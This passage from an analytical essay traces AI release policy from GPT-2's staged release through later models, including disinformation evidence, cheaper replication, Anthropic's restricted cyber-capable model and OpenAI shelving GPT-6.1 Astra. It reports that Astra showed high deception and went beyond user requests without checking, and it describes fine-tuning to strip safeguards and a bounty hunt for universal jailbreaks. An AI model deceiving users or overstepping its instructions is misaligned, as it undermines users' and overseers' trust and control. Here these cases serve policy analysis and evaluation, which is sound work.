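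OpenAI also looked for people who were misusing GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues divided potential abusers into three tiers: people with few skills and resources, people able to build a malicious product such as a spam tool, and well-funded groups with long-term aims, including state-backed ones. They found some discussion of misuse on public forums, mostly soon after the February announcement, from people who seemed to understand little about machine learning. The researchers attributed this interest to the press coverage, so the publicity that Lipton objected to may have briefly attracted people interested in misusing the model.

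In November OpenAI reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". People had talked about using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI had found no code or instructions for doing it. This is decent evidence about amateurs, who discuss their plans in public, but weak evidence about states, which do not. OpenAI admitted that it could not know of every threat. The search also cannot show what would have happened if the full model had been public from February, because for most of that time only a small group outside OpenAI could use it.

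Clark has since become more cautious about such forecasts. In a 2024 essay quoted by Willison, he wrote that it is hard to predict when a risk will arrive and how severe it will be, and called basing present policy on imagined future risks "a big problem". He still supported OpenAI's 2019 recommendation that governments monitor AI more systematically.

### The replications

Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, was the first to announce publicly that he had trained a model as large as the full GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) estimated that the project took about 200 hours of work and €600 to €800 in cloud costs. Training took about a week on a cluster of Google's machine-learning chips. He had planned to publish the result but decided against it after discussions with other people. His addendum reported that the model performed significantly worse than OpenAI's.

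Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, did better. They published their model, OpenGPT-2, in August, shortly after OpenAI had released the 774M version and said that nobody had yet released a full-size model. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues reported perplexities similar to the original's on most datasets. They valued the computing, which Google provided, at about $50,000, the same as Howard's first estimate from February.

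The pair also had to rebuild WebText. They followed OpenAI's method as far as its paper described it, and chose their own rules for cleaning the text, such as dropping documents of fewer than 128 tokens. For the training program, they adapted the code for Grover and kept most of its settings. They also used the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, which OpenAI had published with its small models. Their work was easy partly because others had published their tools. Grover's developers had withheld their largest models but released the code the students needed.

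They gave two reasons for publishing. Delaying release makes sense only if a model is hard to copy, and "two masters students, with no prior experience in language modeling" had copied this one. They also agreed with Grover's developers that large models were the best tool for detecting generated text. *GPT-2 Model Replication* (2023), an entry in the AI vulnerability database AVID, treated the case as proof that a bad actor with enough skill and computing power could have done the same. That seems right. Google would presumably not have provided the computing power for a disinformation campaign, but a state could easily have paid for it.

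Withholding kept a model of this size and quality from the general public for a little over six months, longer than Lipton's month or two and at the upper end of what Howard and Zelikman had expected. Technical difficulty probably explains only part of the delay. Several groups had replicated GPT-2 by August without publishing a full-sized model, so the delay also depended on their restraint, and it ended when two students decided to publish one. The delay was shorter for an organisation willing to train a model privately. Training costs kept falling afterwards, although the $20 training run of 2024 produced only the smallest GPT-2, as Willison (2024) noted in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*.

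The students' dataset, OpenWebText, outlasted their model. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reported that it was downloaded about 1.2 million times in February 2023, more than any other dataset on Hugging Face. Gokaslan said it was popular because OpenAI had never released the original dataset, WebText. Facebook had used OpenWebText, an unauthorised copy of WebText, in developing RoBERTa, the model on which OpenAI built its best tool for detecting GPT-2's writing.

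## How release decisions after GPT-2 compare, 2020 to 2026

Zsolnai-Fehér asked in 2019 whether researchers should publish everything or hold some of it back. Since then, most large developers have let people use their models while keeping the weights. Irene Solaiman, first author of OpenAI's 2019 report on GPT-2, later moved to Hugging Face and arranged the options on a scale. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguishes six levels:

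| Level | What outsiders get | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | No access, though the developer may announce the model | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | A series of releases, with time between them to study risks | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Use through a website or app | ChatGPT, Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Queries sent from the user's own programs, sometimes also fine-tuning | GPT-3 |
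| Downloadable | The weights, but not every component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM, GPT-J |

An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another. The more open a release is, the more thoroughly outsiders can study the model and the less control its developer has over misuse. Developers separately decide who gets access, which Solaiman calls gating. They can limit an API to approved customers or send weights only to approved researchers, but gating weights is unreliable because anyone who has the file can pass it on. Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, but the weights leaked 12 days after the first stage.

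Staged release is hard to place on the scale because it is a schedule, not a level of access. Solaiman notes that GPT-2 would count as downloadable today.

She also found that restricted access to language models became more common after GPT-2. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters were mostly near the open end, while the more powerful ones from large companies were mostly closed. OpenAI's example may have contributed, as Hugh Zhang had feared in 2019. But companies also withhold models to protect their business, and the two motives can't be distinguished from the timing alone.

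The later decisions differ from the GPT-2 case in what the developer feared, what it withheld and what evidence it had:

| Model | What the developer feared | What it withheld, and from whom | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Fake news, impersonation, spam | Larger models' weights, from the public, for up to nine months | Selected samples, later surveys and detection tests |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Much the same | Weights, from the public; queries, from unapproved users | Tests of whether readers could spot its articles |
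| gpt-oss (2025) | Help with biological weapons and cyberattacks | Training data; the weights went to everyone | OpenAI's own attempts to make the model dangerous |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Cyberattacks | All access, from everyone but selected organisations | Real software flaws, benchmarks, a government test |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (2026) | Deception and overstepping by the model itself | The whole model, from all customers | OpenAI's internal tests |

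### GPT-3 and the sale of access

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020 but did not publish the weights. The model had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the full GPT-2. Approved users could query it through an API, which soon became a paid service. OpenAI said it would cut off anyone who used it for harassment, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing. It reasoned that a company can withdraw access to an API if a harmful use turns up, but cannot recall published weights. It also said that income from the API would help pay for its research. The restriction therefore served both safety and business, and outsiders could not tell how much each had influenced the decision.

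The evidence that GPT-3 could deceive people was better than the evidence for GPT-2 had been in February 2019. In OpenAI's test, readers correctly judged whether short news articles were written by a human or a machine 52% of the time with GPT-3, barely better than guessing, compared with 76% for the smallest model in the same family.

GPT-3's output also needed less human selection. Max Woolf, a programmer quoted by Willison, estimated in July 2020 that 30 to 40% of the tweets he generated with GPT-3 were usable as comedy, compared with 5 to 10% with GPT-2. At the middle of those ranges, finding ten good tweets would mean reading about 29 from GPT-3 or 133 from GPT-2. Woolf still considered the failure rate far too high for a product that ran unsupervised.

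Withholding GPT-3's weights delayed imitators for longer than withholding GPT-2's had. Meta and BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, released models of about the same size in 2022, roughly two years after GPT-3.

### Whether the feared disinformation arrived

Language models have made disinformation cheaper to produce, but there is much less evidence that they have made it more effective. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), by Morgan Wack and colleagues, documents one of the clearest cases, that of DCWeekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. In September 2023 the site began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles. It then published more, on a wider range of subjects, and in a survey experiment the new articles were about as persuasive as the old ones. This supports Zsolnai-Fehér's point that speed was the danger. The site's use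 of the model began four and a half years after the GPT-2 announcement, longer than the one or two years Jack Clark had forecast.

In June 2025 OpenAI described several covert influence campaigns whose accounts it had banned. One, which probably originated in China, used ChatGPT to write posts and replies to them, so that the posts seemed to have started a discussion. This is close to the astroturfing Eric Zelikman had feared. But Ben Nimmo, who led OpenAI's investigations, told the US broadcaster NPR that these campaigns had generally not gained more engagement by using AI.

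Wack's survey measured reactions to articles, not effects on an election or on public opinion. OpenAI reports only the campaigns it catches among its own users, and it has no records of people who run downloaded models on their own computers. But DCWeekly used a model whose weights OpenAI had never released, so withholding the weights did not prevent that misuse.

### OpenAI's return to open weights

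In the summer of 2025 OpenAI twice postponed its first language model with public weights since GPT-2. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the company needed time for more safety tests because "once weights are out, they can’t be pulled back", as quoted in Samaa TV's *OpenAI shocks developers with surprise delay of open model*. OpenAI released two models under the name gpt-oss on 5 August. It did not release the training data, so the models are downloadable but not fully open on Solaiman's scale.

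OpenAI was now mainly worried about biological weapons and cyberattacks. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune a model to remove its safeguards, so OpenAI tried this itself before the release, training the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The altered model did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its threshold for high risk in both fields. It was at most slightly better at biology than the open models already available.

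This was a better test than anything OpenAI published when it announced GPT-2. In 2019, outsiders at the Middlebury Institute tried out an attacker's fine-tuning. The 2025 test still covered only the methods OpenAI's staff knew about, and the weights will remain available to people who find better ones. OpenAI also relied partly on the argument it had used for the full GPT-2, that the public already had something nearly as good.

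### Cheaper training and shorter delays

A developer that keeps its weights back still cannot stop others from training a similar model, and this has become far cheaper. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published a comparison in January 2026, which Willison quotes. By his account, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's machine-learning chips for 168 hours, at $8 per chip per hour:

32 × 168 × $8 ≈ $43,000

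Karpathy could match GPT-2's average score on a set of 22 tests after about three hours of training on a machine with eight Nvidia processors, for about $73. The cost had fallen 600-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 2.5 a year. His model may not match GPT-2 at other tasks, such as writing about unicorns, and the $73 excludes the cost of the research that made such cheap training possible.

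If the cost keeps falling at that rate, a model that costs C to train comes within reach of someone with a budget B after t years:

t = ln(C ÷ B) ÷ ln 2.5

At Karpathy's rate, an imitator with $50 million would have to wait about nine months to reproduce a model that costs $100 million, and one with $1 million would have to wait about five years. A state that can spend $100 million wouldn't have to wait at all. These figures are only illustrations, because the rate comes from one small model and costs may fall at a different rate for large ones. They do suggest that withholding works better against amateurs than against governments, as Jeremy Howard had suspected about GPT-2.

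Withholding a model therefore mostly gives people time to prepare, and its value depends on what they can do in that time. In 2019 they could discuss the problem and improve detectors, but they could not make the public immune to fake text. By contrast, once someone finds a software flaw, the software's owner can usually fix it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI employees, used this argument on 7 April 2026 when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model could find software flaws and write exploits, programs that use a flaw to break in. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company warned that it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

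Anthropic gave access only to members of a programme described in its *Project Glasswing*. Partners at launch included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free usage to find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. By June the programme had grown to roughly 200 partners in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. OpenAI had also shared the larger GPT-2 models with selected partners, but they could only study the danger, while Anthropic's partners could reduce it by repairing the flaws they found.

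The restriction revived a complaint Matt Gardner had made in 2019, that researchers could not examine GPT-2. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a sceptic who thought the announcement "smells overhyped" and objected that outsiders could not evaluate the model themselves. Anthropic did publish a 244-page account of the model's abilities, which *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* noted was its first for a model it was not selling, but an account from the developer is not an independent check.

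In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the British government's AI Security Institute reported a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Claude Mythos Preview completed one of these simulations, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. No other model had completed it.

The most useful outside assessment is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index of exploitation skill. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Some sceptics had thought the two models were equal, partly because they used results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview.

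The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws made public was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was paying for a huge search at the time, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. A useful test was curl, a widely used program for transferring data, whose developers had reportedly already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, as earlier models had been, and that it probably stood out by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered.

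The case for restricting Mythos Preview therefore rests mainly on exploitation, but it is much better supported than OpenAI's case was in February 2019. Anthropic could cite specific flaws that the software's owners had confirmed and fixed, while OpenAI had mostly a forecast and some hand-picked samples.

### General release with safeguards

The restriction on models of this class lasted about two months. On 9 June Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale and gave Glasswing's members Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers check requests. If one detects a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older, weaker model answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, though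 it admitted the classifiers also caught harmless requests.

At each stage of GPT-2's release in 2019, OpenAI gave everyone a larger model. Anthropic could give different people different versions of one model because it kept the weights on servers it controlled. If users can download a model, they can switch off its filters.

The release's safety thus depended on how well the classifiers worked. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the safeguards on a wide range of requests. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, although the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks and aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch in time.

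Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic said complying meant turning them off for every customer, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). It believed the government was concerned about a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards against finding software flaws, and it described the problem as narrow, the law firm Greenberg Traurig reported in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day, according to an announcement also quoted by Willison (2026).

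The episode showed that a developer can withdraw a hosted model, as OpenAI had argued for GPT-3, and that a government can force it to. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that the Trump administration also asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and to let officials approve customers one by one. In September OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first and promised it to paying customers within days. It planned to keep the model's strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In 2019 OpenAI made such decisions without any government's approval.

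### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how the model itself behaved. It had planned to offer the model in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026, but researchers raised concerns during internal tests, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model was also willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them.

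Much of the 2019 argument does not apply to this decision. Customers who want a reliable assistant have no reason to seek out a deceptive one, whereas a propagandist without GPT-2 could look for a similar model elsewhere. OpenAI could therefore protect its customers even if a competitor's model had the same fault. The charge of publicity-seeking is also weaker, because OpenAI gave up a product launch that was weeks away and confirmed the decision after The Wall Street Journal had reported it. In 2019, OpenAI had briefed journalists in advance.

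Outsiders still had to trust OpenAI's test results because they could not examine the model. Withholding a model from release also doesn't protect the company that built it if its own staff keep using it. Jain acknowledged that danger when she said development had to be safe "no matter whether that’s in the company" or in a product.
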